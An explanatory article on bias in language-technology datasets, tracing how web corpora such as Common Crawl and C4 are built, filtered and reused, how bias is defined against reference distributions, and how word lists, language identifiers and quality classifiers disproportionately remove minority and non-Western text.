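# Dataset bias in language technology: how biased text resources shape models and harm people

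## How language datasets are made and reused

Language technology is software that processes or produces human language, such as search engines, translation systems, spam filters and chatbots. The research field behind it is called natural language processing (NLP). Nearly all of these systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, so their behaviour depends heavily on those examples. Dataset bias is a systematic skew in the examples, such as text that leaves out some groups of speakers or repeats stereotypes about them. A skewed dataset can make a product work badly for some people, and because developers share datasets, the same skew can appear in many products.

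### The main kinds of language resource

A language resource is any reusable collection of language data. The largest are corpora (singular: corpus), bodies of text that usually have no labels. Much of their text comes from Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has been copying web pages since 2008 and gives its archive away free. By Common Crawl's own count, the batch for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages, or about 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) draws on interviews with the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer. It reports that Common Crawl considers the archive neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it, and rejects the description "a copy of the internet", which journalists and developers sometimes use.

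Labelled datasets are much smaller. They pair each piece of text with an answer that a person supplied. In SQuAD, for example, people wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and marked the words in each paragraph that answer them.

A lexicon is a list of words, sometimes with a score or category beside each one. For example, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words" was created to keep a search engine from suggesting such words as a user typed, and other people later used it to filter web pages. A knowledge base stores facts or word meanings as linked entries. BabelNet, for example, merges encyclopedias and dictionaries in hundreds of languages, and has entries for both general concepts such as "movie" and particular things such as *The Matrix*.

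Word embeddings are a less obvious case because a program computes them from a corpus. Each word gets a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. Developers download these lists and build on them without handling the original text. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* examined seven such ready-made sets, including one computed from a Google News corpus of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

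Preference data, the newest kind, records which of two model answers to the same request a person liked better. In 2022, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released HH-RLHF, a widely used set in which paid workers judged pairs of replies for helpfulness and for harmfulness.

### From text predictor to product

A language model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers in stages, using different datasets at different stages.

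Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict text from a corpus. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) uses a baseline in which the software hides 15% of the tokens in a passage at random and adjusts the model's parameters until it gets better at filling the gaps. In "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the model might have to restore "for", "inviting" and "last". The web is such an attractive source because nobody has to label the text; the hidden words are the answers.

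Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as answering questions. Raffel and colleagues measured how much pre-training contributes by training the same model on each task with and without it. On SQuAD, the model answered about 81% of questions exactly correctly with pre-training and 50% without. On English-to-French translation, where the task dataset was already very large, pre-training made almost no difference. Developers with little labelled data of their own therefore have the most to gain from pre-training on somebody else's corpus.

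Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers typically train the model on example answers, then use preference data or other rewards to make the favoured kind of answer more likely. Prompting comes later and changes no parameters. A user or developer writes an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continues from there. Navigli, Conia and Ross (2023), in *Biases in Large Language Models*, point out that the choice of fine-tuning data or prompt wording can also introduce biases, so a model could still be biased even if its original training corpus were not.

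In this process, a dataset or general model that others build on is called "upstream", and the task model or product they build is called "downstream". The terms are relative, so one model can be both.

### One chain of reuse: C4, T5 and UnifiedQA

The following chain dates from 2019 and 2020, and its models are small compared with current ones. It is still useful because researchers published enough about each step to show what each user could know about the data.

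Raffel and colleagues at Google built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot to get clean English text for pre-training. They found that most of the snapshot was menus, error messages, duplicates and other material that wasn't natural language, so they filtered it with simple rules. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and had at least three words. They removed any page with fewer than five sentences, a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or a word from the bad-words list. They also removed passages that repeated elsewhere and any page that an automatic detector was less than 99% sure was English. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that C4 kept 365 million of the 1.1 billion documents in the English part of the snapshot.

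The cleaning raised the model's scores on every benchmark the team reported. But the team compared using all the rules with using none, so the result does not show whether any single rule, including the bad-words list, helped.

The builders of C4 had the address and text of every page in their source, and they knew when the crawler had collected it. They generally could not see who had written a page, because web text seldom includes that information, and they could not inspect pages that the crawler had never reached.

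The team then used C4 to pre-train a model called T5. They published the cleaning rules and released the corpus through a public catalogue, but in practice outsiders got scripts that rebuilt the corpus and cost thousands of dollars to run. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, hosted a copy for download, together with two less filtered versions that let people check what the rules had removed. Their audit found, among other things, that the bad-words rule disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. Even this much access was unusual. Raffel and colleagues note in their own paper that developers often do not release pre-training datasets alongside their models.

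Someone who downloads T5 sees even less of the corpus, because the file holds parameters and cannot be used to look up the pages behind a given answer. The model's vocabulary still shows a few traces of the corpus. It is a fixed set of 32,000 word pieces, which the team drew mostly from the cleaned C4. Dodge and colleagues noticed that words on the blocklist are therefore missing from it, and that T5 has to read "sex" as "s" followed by "ex".

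Raffel and colleagues pre-trained their final T5 models on labelled tasks as well as C4. *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (2021) notes that a later release, version 1.1, used no labelled data in pre-training. The two releases have nearly the same name but were pre-trained on different data, which users can miss if they don't know to check.

The last link is a question-answering model. In *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) further trained the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion parameters, on eight question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. This took about 36 hours. They offered the resulting model as a starting point for further fine-tuning.

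The UnifiedQA paper describes the data that the researchers added themselves. For example, it identifies one of the eight datasets as English exams from Chinese middle and high schools. It gives T5 as the starting point but doesn't describe the far larger body of text T5 was trained on, and it never mentions C4 or Common Crawl. This was ordinary practice, and there is no reason to suspect concealment, since the T5 paper was public. Still, UnifiedQA users who wanted to know what text the model was trained on needed a second paper to learn the name of the corpus and a third to learn much about its contents. The third, by Dodge and colleagues, came out the year after UnifiedQA.

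### Why reuse is normal, and how one flaw spreads

Making new data takes a lot of work. *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* puts the pace of labelling for SQuAD at about one question a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour day. SQuAD's first version has some 87,000 training questions, so at that rate one person would need around 180 working days. Common Crawl's director told Baack that running a web crawler is also difficult, and that a researcher may need a billion pages before a study can begin.

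Researchers reuse datasets partly because of money, but also because they judge a new model by comparing it with older ones, and a comparison means little if the training data differ too much. BigScience, a 2021–2022 collaboration, set out to build more open and more multilingual datasets than the leading companies had. According to Baack, it still included a filtered version of Common Crawl, because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models. The need for comparison can keep a dataset in use even among researchers who would have preferred an alternative.

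Datasets are easy to reuse. *Datasets* (Lhoest, Villanova del Moral and colleagues, 2021) describes a software library from the company Hugging Face that loads any of more than 650 datasets with one line of code. The most popular downloads were familiar English benchmarks such as SQuAD. This easy access keeps old datasets in use. A labelled dataset from a shared competition in 2000 was still widely used more than twenty years later. A dataset's age can matter a good deal. Navigli and colleagues cite SemCor, the standard dataset for teaching systems which sense of a word a writer intends. Most of its text dates from the 1960s, and "mouse" never appears in it as a computer device. Researchers keep using it largely because a replacement would take trained annotators a lot of time.

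As a result, many developers rely on a few sources. Baack found that most reuse or recreate one of a handful of existing filtered versions of Common Crawl, with C4 among the most popular. Google used C4 to train two very large models, T5 and the Switch Transformer. Four different organisations trained GPT-3, LLaMA, Falcon and Pythia on text from Common Crawl. (Common Crawl made up more than 80% of the tokens OpenAI assembled for GPT-3, which is the figure Baack gives, but 60% of the tokens used in training, which is the figure Dodge and colleagues give.) A questionable choice in a widely used source, such as filtering with a list compiled for search suggestions, can therefore affect many systems whose developers did not make it and may not know of it.

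A flaw that spreads to many models does not necessarily do much damage in each, since later training can weaken or hide it. Not all models draw on the same data either, as Baack notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers. Critics of shared datasets sometimes overlook that when many models rest on one public corpus, a single audit is informative about all of them. Baack credits Common Crawl with making generative AI easier to scrutinise in many ways, which private data does not allow. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) observes that researchers could trace gender and racial biases in earlier word embeddings to the underlying corpus, but that the size of newer datasets and the secrecy about their composition now hinder this work.

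### Representational and allocational harm

Researchers commonly divide the harm that can follow into two kinds. Dodge and colleagues take this distinction from 2017 work by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach.

Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, for example when it stereotypes, demeans or erases the group. *A World Full of Stereotypes* cites translation tools that fall back on gender stereotypes when they translate the names of professions. Allocational harm occurs when a system withholds a job, a service or another good from members of a group. The same paper mentions a large technology company whose recruiting program discriminated by gender.

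Allocational and representational harms are not always easy to separate. Dodge and colleagues class the removal of minority-related text from C4 as allocational, arguing that models will then work poorly for the people concerned, who will miss out on the benefits of tools such as translation and search. The removal could equally be called representational, since it also erases those people from the training data.

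## What it means to call a dataset biased

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2022), describes statistical bias as an effect that systematically distorts a result, unlike random error, which may distort any one result but balances out on average. Collecting more data by the same method reduces random error but not bias.

Bias also differs from low quality. A dataset full of mistakes may not be biased if the mistakes affect everyone equally, and a clean, carefully made dataset can still be badly biased.

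### Selection, label and association bias

*Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) formally defines several kinds of bias. Each is a mismatch between the data and an "ideal distribution", the proportions the data should have for a given use.

Selection bias exists when the people who produced the text differ systematically from the people the system will serve. For an attribute A, such as age, the distribution among the writers, Q(A), differs from the distribution among future users, P(A). The standard example is grammar-analysis software, which developers traditionally trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles from the 1980s and 1990s. It works best on the language of middle-aged white men, who wrote most of those articles. The articles were professionally edited, so poor quality did not cause the bias, and adding more from the same paper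 would not have corrected it. By contrast, a developer who samples 1,000 future users at random might by chance get 18% older people instead of 20%, and a larger sample would correct that.

Label bias exists when the labels on some group's text differ systematically from the labels the text should have. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, measure it as the largest gap between any two groups' average labels, comparing only texts that mean the same thing. A simpler version of their formula compares the raw averages without this condition, so a gap could also mean that the groups wrote different things.

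Random label errors are slips that happen regardless of who wrote the post, such as a tired annotator occasionally clicking the wrong button. If confusing instructions lead annotators to mislabel 30% of every group's posts, the dataset is poor but not biased against any group. A dataset with only 3% of its labels wrong could be much more biased if nearly all the errors were harmless posts by one group that annotators marked as offensive. Label bias is also independent of selection bias, since a representative sample can have skewed labels and an unrepresentative one can have correct labels.

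A dataset has association bias when its text links social groups unevenly with traits, roles or sentiments, for example by mentioning male doctors and female nurses more often than female doctors and male nurses. Shah and colleagues call this "semantic bias" and point out that the relevant population is words in context, not people. Recruiting a better mix of authors might therefore not remove it, since women can also write mostly about male doctors.

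Researchers often measure associations by co-occurrence, or how often two words appear near each other. A common statistic, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of P(g, t) / (P(g) × P(t)), where g is a word for a group and t is a word for a trait or job. It is zero when the two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive when they appear together more often. Small counts can mislead. If an occupation has only four gendered mentions, all four will be male one time in sixteen even when writers are equally likely to mention either sex. Garbled text is a different problem, which would tend to weaken all associations rather than skew a particular one.

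### Biased compared with what?

All these definitions compare the data with a reference. For selection bias, the reference is the population that the system will serve, and for label bias it is the true label. For association bias, somebody has to choose the reference. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) define social bias as the divergence of observed associations from reference associations, which could come from an ideal such as equal association, the state of society, or a model's own training data. They note that a translation model that reproduces its training data exactly is unbiased relative to those data but may well be biased relative to society.

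An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that a corpus links an occupation with women in 20% of its gendered mentions. Women hold 35% of the jobs, and an equal split would be 50%. A simple measure of the gap is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

- From the job figures: ½ × (|0.20 − 0.35| + |0.80 − 0.65|) = 0.15
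- From an equal split: ½ × (|0.20 − 0.50| + |0.80 − 0.50|) = 0.30

The corpus is biased by both standards, but twice as far from one as from the other. The verdict changes more sharply for other corpora:

| Women's share of gendered mentions | Distance from job figures (35%) | Distance from equal split (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 35% | 0 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0 |

A corpus at 35% is perfect by the job figures and biased by the equal split, and a corpus at 50% is the other way round. The distance also has no sign. Measured against the job figures, the corpora at 20% and 50% get the same score, although one understates women's presence and the other overstates it. (Readers who compare papers should check the formula too. Bommasani and Liang leave out the half, so their numbers would be 0.30 and 0.60 for the original corpus.)

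Pointwise mutual information also has a built-in reference, which is the rest of the corpus. If women account for 20% of gendered mentions across all occupations, the statistic is zero for an occupation where they also account for 20%. A corpus that underrepresents women throughout can therefore pass this test for every occupation.

Researchers have used several of these standards. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad set of tests for language models, uses the equal split. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) also uses US labour statistics in its study of the Dolma corpus, where only 28 of 220 occupations lean female.

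Taking job figures as the reference also involves decisions, such as which country and year to use. Job figures are counts of people, whereas corpus figures are counts of mentions, and a few famous people can account for many mentions. The better reference depends on the use. Software that estimates the make-up of a workforce from text needs job figures, but an equal split is easier to defend for a tool that writes about imaginary workers.

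Shah and colleagues accept that people may never agree on an ideal distribution, and suggest agreeing on a direction of change instead. In the invented example, raising women's share from 20% brings the corpus closer to both standards until it reaches 35%. A developer has to choose between the standards only beyond that point.

### Three hard cases

NIST distinguishes statistical bias from systemic bias, also called historical bias, which arises when the ordinary practices of institutions favour some groups, with or without conscious prejudice. If such practices kept women out of an occupation, a corpus that matches labour statistics exactly records the result, so it can be free of statistical bias and still carry historical bias. A developer cannot answer a complaint about historical bias by showing that the figures are right, because the complaint isn't about accuracy. Critics of such a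 corpus should admit that they want the data to differ from the world, and explain why.

Some datasets differ from the world on purpose. WinoBias tests whether software relies on gender stereotypes when it works out whom a pronoun refers to. Its makers used 40 occupations equally often, so each accounts for 2.5% of the examples, and paired each occupation with male and female pronouns in equal numbers. Zhang and colleagues compare the occupations' shares with US labour statistics, where teachers, the most common, account for 6.9%, and report "a significant representativeness bias". They also explain that the equal shares make the test well controlled. The difference counts as bias under their formula, but the word is unhelpful here because WinoBias was not meant to resemble the labour market.

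Whether a history archive full of past prejudice counts as biased depends almost entirely on its purpose. Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, holds that researchers should not manipulate a corpus that represents what they are studying, and that people who study social bias should keep the racist comments in. For a historian of prejudice, racist articles in old newspapers are evidence, and deleting them would create a selection bias. The archive could still have a selection bias if the historian wants to know what ordinary people thought and the papers mostly printed editors and officials. It would be unsuitable for training a general-purpose chatbot, both because of who wrote it and because of the prejudiced associations it contains. Rogers makes a similar point about GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on web pages that Reddit users had shared. The pages were a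 representative sample for modelling those users' view of the world, but not the general population's.

A hate speech dataset must contain slurs so that software can learn to detect them. Their frequency is therefore not a bias, though it would be in a dataset meant to represent everyday language. A hate speech dataset can still be biased if it covers insults against some groups and omits others, or if annotators mark a group's friendly use of a word about itself as hateful. It can also contain accidental associations. Rogers cites the finding that words like "football" may occur often in abusive tweets, from which a model could learn to associate sports fans with violence.

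### What researchers have meant by "bias"

Researchers have often not stated the standard by which they call something biased. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read all 146 papers they could find on "bias" in systems that process written text, and sorted them by the harm that motivated the work and the harm that the proposed technique addressed. They found that papers used the same term for different things. In some, "racial bias" meant that word embeddings placed African American names closer to unpleasant words, which affects how software treats text about Black people. In others, it meant that toxicity detectors rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive, which penalises what Black people write.

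The papers' motivations often did not match their techniques. Thirty papers cited allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Stereotyping motivated 50 papers and was the target of 58 techniques. Some papers justified studying stereotypes in embeddings by citing possible later effects on how job applications are filtered, but did not measure those effects.

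Twenty-three of the surveyed papers (16%) stated only a vague motivation or none. Another 32% showed no apparent ethical concern and often discussed only how well the system performed. Blodgett and colleagues also argue that even papers with a clear motivation often fail to explain which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why. One, for example, warned of "problematic biases" in hiring aids without describing them. The survey quotes examples of this failure but gives no count, so it doesn't establish how common it was.

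Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers say explicitly who is harmed and how, treat representational harm as serious in its own right, and work with the communities affected. A distance such as 0.15 is a fact whether or not anyone is harmed, but the number alone gives no reason to prefer one reference to another, or to count women in occupations instead of, say, left-handed people. Someone who calls the distance a problem therefore needs to explain who is harmed and how.

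Datasets used to test for bias have the same weakness. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examined four benchmarks made of contrasting sentence pairs and found that they often lacked a clear account of what they measured. One of them, CrowS-Pairs, pairs a sentence about a stereotype with another that is meant to differ only in the group it names. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyping sentence, and the ideal is 50%. But if a pair does not express a real stereotype, or its sentences differ in some other way, the result reveals little about stereotyping, and a score of 50% is poor evidence of fairness.

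In their handbook chapter *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Talat and Blodgett (2025) call bias an "essentially contested" concept, one with several understandings that can conflict. They list four example measures, each of which treats some form of equality as ideal. They also put poor quality of service, where a technology works worse for some groups, in a separate category. This arguably describes what C4's missing minority text could cause better than allocational harm does. They report that definitions of bias are still often unclear or unjustified, but they base this on the 2020 survey and a 2022 review, so it is weak evidence about more recent work.

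### Whether any dataset can be neutral

Rogers argues that no corpus is neutral, because every corpus is a sample of what certain people wrote, with their vocabulary, interests and values. If nobody records who those people were, the corpus is an unknown mixture of their writing rather than a standard form of the language. In her view, developers who take whatever text is easiest to get are also curating their data, but with less thought. Their choices affect people's language as well as the model's, because people pick up language from what they read, and models now write much of it. When Rogers published the paper in 2021, GPT-3 was already producing 4.5 billion words a day.

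Rogers answers several arguments against deliberate curation, including one from an anonymous reviewer of her paper, who objected that training sets are now so large that they are "the entire data universe" rather than samples. She replies that these sets leave out most speech and much of what people write on closed platforms, and that people have unequal access to technology and unequal power to protect their privacy and copyright. Her reply is convincing, since even Common Crawl does not consider its archive representative.

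The NLP researcher Yoav Goldberg raised a better objection, that some uses require a model of how people use language, not of how they should. Rogers accepts this for research on language and society, provided someone checks whether the corpus represents its subject. But most developers want a system that performs a task, and data in natural proportions may not suit that task. She observes that most questions in daily life are about the time and the weather, so a natural sample of them would be poor training data for a question-answering system.

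Goldberg and others have also proposed keeping hateful text in the training data, so that a model can learn to recognise it and avoid producing it. Rogers regards this as an empirical question and thinks the two approaches can work together. Developers would still have to find and label hateful text to test whether the method worked.

Another objection is that AI has advanced by letting models find patterns in huge datasets, without people deciding in advance what the models should learn. Rogers answers that deep-learning systems were still brittle on cases that their data didn't cover well. Models have improved so much since 2021 that this answer is weaker today, but her main argument does not depend on it. Others object that a perfect dataset is impossible, and she replies that it is still possible to make a better one.

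The hardest objection concerns whose values should guide the curation. People face discrimination by skin tone in both India and the United States, but skin tone stands for race in the United States and for ethnicity, caste and class in India. A dataset balanced for one country could fail to address the problem in the other. Rogers agrees that there is no single correct answer, and wants developers to make different choices openly, stating whom their data represent and for what purpose.

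She shows that developers cannot avoid choosing, but a deliberate choice will not necessarily turn out better than a careless one. The builders of C4 chose their bad-words rule deliberately, and it removed text by and about minorities. Datasets can also differ in how biased they are, even though none is neutral. In the invented example, the corpus at 35% is closer than the corpus at 20% to both the job figures and the equal split.

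## Whose writing is collected and whose is filtered out

Before a web page can enter a training corpus, someone has to publish it, a crawler has to find it, and it has to pass filters for language, vocabulary and style. Selection bias can enter at any of these steps, and the losses multiply, so the total can be large even when no single step looks drastic. If four steps each keep 80% of one group's pages and 95% of everyone else's, the corpus ends up with 41% of the group's pages and 81% of the rest.

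### Who writes, and what the crawler finds

People who write on the open web are not representative of language users. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that few Wikipedia editors are women or rural people, and that a small number of editors write most of the content. It also cites 2016 figures showing that 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. Reddit users' choices shaped OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. In OpenWebText, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents.

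Dodge and colleagues estimated where C4's pages came from by looking up the server locations of 175,000 randomly chosen addresses. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of them. For every 10,000 American pages there were about 340 from India, 10 from the Philippines, 6 from Pakistan and 3 from Nigeria (roughly 27 Nigerian pages in the whole sample), although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Server location doesn't reliably indicate where a page's author is, because a business in Lagos can rent space in an American data centre. The true gap is probably smaller, but these data can't show by how much.

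The largest single source in C4 was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the site's patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so much of that text may be machine-translated. About 92% of C4's pages dated from 2011 to 2019, judging by when the Internet Archive first copied them.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used better evidence of authorship, the descriptions site owners write of themselves on their "about" pages. They collected 10.3 million English-language websites from Common Crawl. Three-quarters belonged to organisations, and most of those with an identifiable country were American or British. India came third. The data excludes sites without an "about" page.

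### What language identification keeps

Most corpus builders next run a program that guesses each page's language, typically from short sequences of letters, and gives a confidence score. The builder chooses the minimum score for keeping a page, which was 99% for C4 and 65% for FineWeb, a more recent English corpus.

A page can fail this test even if it is in English. Lucy and colleagues found that one common program, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the pages included Chinese or another local language beside the English. Others contained names of products, people and places that the program handled poorly. Asian sites also differ in subject matter, with many listing industrial goods, but Asia still had the lowest scores on all four programs after the researchers allowed for topic and page length. They found no significant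 link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product. Their sample included only pages that another program had already rated as more likely English than not, so they may have missed some of the English pages that get removed.

The problems are much worse in small languages. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to check 205 language-specific corpora from five public datasets, usually by reading 100 lines of each. They found no usable lines in 15 of the corpora, and fewer than half the lines were usable in 87. Three of the datasets pair sentences with translations, so a line could also fail because the translation was wrong. The team deliberately focused on the smallest corpora, so these figures do not describe web corpora in general.

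In mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, much of the text labeled Shona was in Kinyarwanda, a related language, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was in Twi, which is spoken mostly in Ghana. Such errors are easy to miss because the languages with the most text dominate any random sample. On average, 72% of mC4's lines were usable when every language counted equally, but 93% were usable when languages were weighted by their amount of text.

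Kreutzer and colleagues had limited success when they filtered the worst corpora in one dataset with a more accurate language identifier. The typical share of text in the right language rose from 14% to 44%, but the identifier also discarded more than three-quarters of the good sentences. For Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, the share rose from 2% to 33%, but the corpus shrank from 22,000 sentences to about 1,000. They also warn of "representation washing", where a long list of supported languages gives a false impression of progress.

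Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, tried to fix this for a corpus of more than 1,000 languages. They chose an identifier that recognises about 1,880 languages, so that fewer would be mislabelled as a similar language. They also set a separate minimum score for each language, one standard deviation below its median score but always between 0.3 and 0.9. To test this formula, they trained models on data filtered at different minimums. The models did best with minimums above 0.8 for Russian and Arabic but around 0.3 for Swahili, and even that removed almost 65% of the text labelled as Swahili. The tests covered only nine languages, so the formula is an extrapolation for nearly all the others.

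### What C4's word list removed

The bad-words list cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%. Dodge and colleagues compared the two versions and found that the list removed 42% of the documents they classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% of White-aligned English and 7.2% of an "other" category. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were White-aligned, 0.07% African American and 0.09% Hispanic-aligned.

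The list was meant to remove offensive and sexual material. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. The remaining 69% may also include harmful text, since the clusters are coarse and a cluster about law can contain abuse.

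Of 22 kinds of identity term, those for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be neither offensive nor sexual, and some of these discussed same-sex marriage. Most of the documents in this small sample were the kind the list was meant to remove, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people.

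The dialect figures depend on a statistical model that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor built in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations. The model links the words in the tweets to census figures on race and ethnicity, and estimates how much of a new document falls into each dialect category. Dodge and colleagues assigned every document to its most likely category. They measured vocabulary associated with certain neighbourhoods and did not know any author's race.

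Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, give strong reasons to distrust the individual labels. Three native speakers of African American English read 1,054 documents that the same model had picked out of C4. They found features of the dialect in only 45% of the documents the model gave a probability of 50–60%, and in only 23% of those it gave a probability above 90%. Many of the errors were lists of search terms or rap artists' names.

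The 42% is therefore a removal rate for documents that the model labelled as African American English, many of which were something else. Lists of song titles probably contain more swear words than ordinary prose, so the rate for real African American English could be lower. But the direction of the effect looks sound. Deas and colleagues used a separate program to look for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as "he be driving", and all became less frequent after filtering with the word list. Their document counts, from the same dialect model, imply a removal rate of 37%. The grammatical check did not cover Hispanic-aligned English, so there is less reason for confidence in the 32%.

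Restoring the removed documents would not by itself represent African American English well. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts in filtered C4 with features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect.

### What quality classifiers reward

A quality classifier scores pages by their resemblance to text that the developers chose as good examples. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages recommended on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers were useful because a school's address can be matched to census data about its area.

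Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools and from richer, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest after controlling for the other factors. A school's average score was about one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. Schools in completely urban counties scored about seven points above those in completely rural ones. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and public schools scored slightly higher than private ones.

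Topic affected the scores far more. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, on average, than one about food. The scores also had little to do with other ideas of quality. News outlets with good and bad records for accuracy scored alike, and the classifier rated Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below amateur fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues did not measure how many articles a real pipeline would discard, and student journalism may not be typical of the web. But they show convincingly that "high quality" here means something like "similar to news, books and Wikipedia".

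Lucy and colleagues found the same pattern in other classifiers. With a copy of the GPT-3 filter, discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of pages would remove 33% of those by home inspectors, because the filter gave low scores to text about property. Individuals did better than organisations under nearly all the filters, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations have professional editors.

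Different filters can also disadvantage different groups. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) identified the people named in Common Crawl pages from August 2024 and counted how many mentions each of seven filters removed. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Part of this gap reflects the list's purpose, since the Western women whose mentions it removed were most often pornographic actors. A quality classifier based on Wikipedia removed a larger share of mentions of Western men (15.1%) than of Western women (12.7%).

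That quality classifier could not replace a toxicity filter. It kept 90.5% of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful, compared with 85% of all sentences.

### How recent open corpora filter text

The open corpora of 2025 and 2026 still use most of these steps. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the data for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Filtering out pages with banned words in their web addresses removed about 1% of the pool. All the rule-based steps together removed 76%, and the English filter removed another 2.5%. *K2-V2* (2025) lists similar stages for another open model, plus the removal of personal information. Its builders also set aside a high-quality subset to use more often in training.

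Rules about length, repetition and symbols get less attention than word lists, but they can remove far more text. Lucy and colleagues tested a widely used set of these rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model. The rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe, a smaller regional gap than CLD2's.

Deas and colleagues provide the broadest measurement of how modern filtering affects a group, covering 12 open corpora. According to the dialect model, African American English made up less than 0.2% of the documents in each. The share was 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which has little filtering, 0.03% in FineWeb, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only FineWeb's more educational pages. These levels are unreliable for the reasons given above, and educational prose tends to be formal whoever writes it, but a thirtyfold drop between two related corpora is hard to dismiss.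 The team also tested 16 automated filters on text from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. The study came out nine months before *Olmo 3* and *K2-V2*, so it doesn't cover either model's final data.

Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test for other languages in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. They translated a sample of web pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with existing English classifiers, and trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the original text. They then kept the top 10% of pages in each language.

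This could spread English-speaking ideas of quality around the world. The team compared the resulting models with others trained on data selected by a classifier that had learned from examples in each language. On a test of cultural knowledge, the two groups averaged almost the same, at 61.6% and 61.4%. Models trained on data from an English-only version of the new classifier scored 59.3%. The result is reassuring about the translation step, but both main classifiers keep only a tenth of the text and could miss the same kinds of writing. The test also measures cultural knowledge rather than whose writing the corpus includes.

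### The case for filtering, and the case for some toxic text

Developers filter text mainly because it improves their models. Penedo and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on data with and without each processing step, and every step improved the average result. Sabolčec and colleagues' educational-quality filter raised a small model's average benchmark score from 38.5% to 41.4%. Earlier work on English had found that models trained on data selected this way could match a baseline with as little as a tenth of the training text, which makes training much cheaper.

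Filtering can also protect the groups it underrepresents, because a group gains little from appearing in a corpus mainly through abuse and caricature. Deas and colleagues' annotators found that C4's word list removed many texts that reinforced stereotypes or were unsuitable for a model to imitate, although they agreed poorly on which texts those were.

Still, less selective filters may bring the same benefits. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that quality classifiers help because they discard bad pages, not because the pages they keep resemble the chosen examples. One classifier had partly learned to score short texts higher. If the paper's main finding holds generally, builders could discard the worst pages without requiring the rest to look like Wikipedia. The best share of pages to keep also depends on how much computing power is available for training.

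Filtering out toxic text involves a separate trade-off between reducing a model's toxic output and preserving its ability to recognise toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested toxicity filters on the Pile, a large English corpus. Removing the most toxic 9% of the data reduced the model's toxic output by about 18% on a combined measure and its ability to recognise toxicity by 1%, so filtering seems worthwhile on those numbers.

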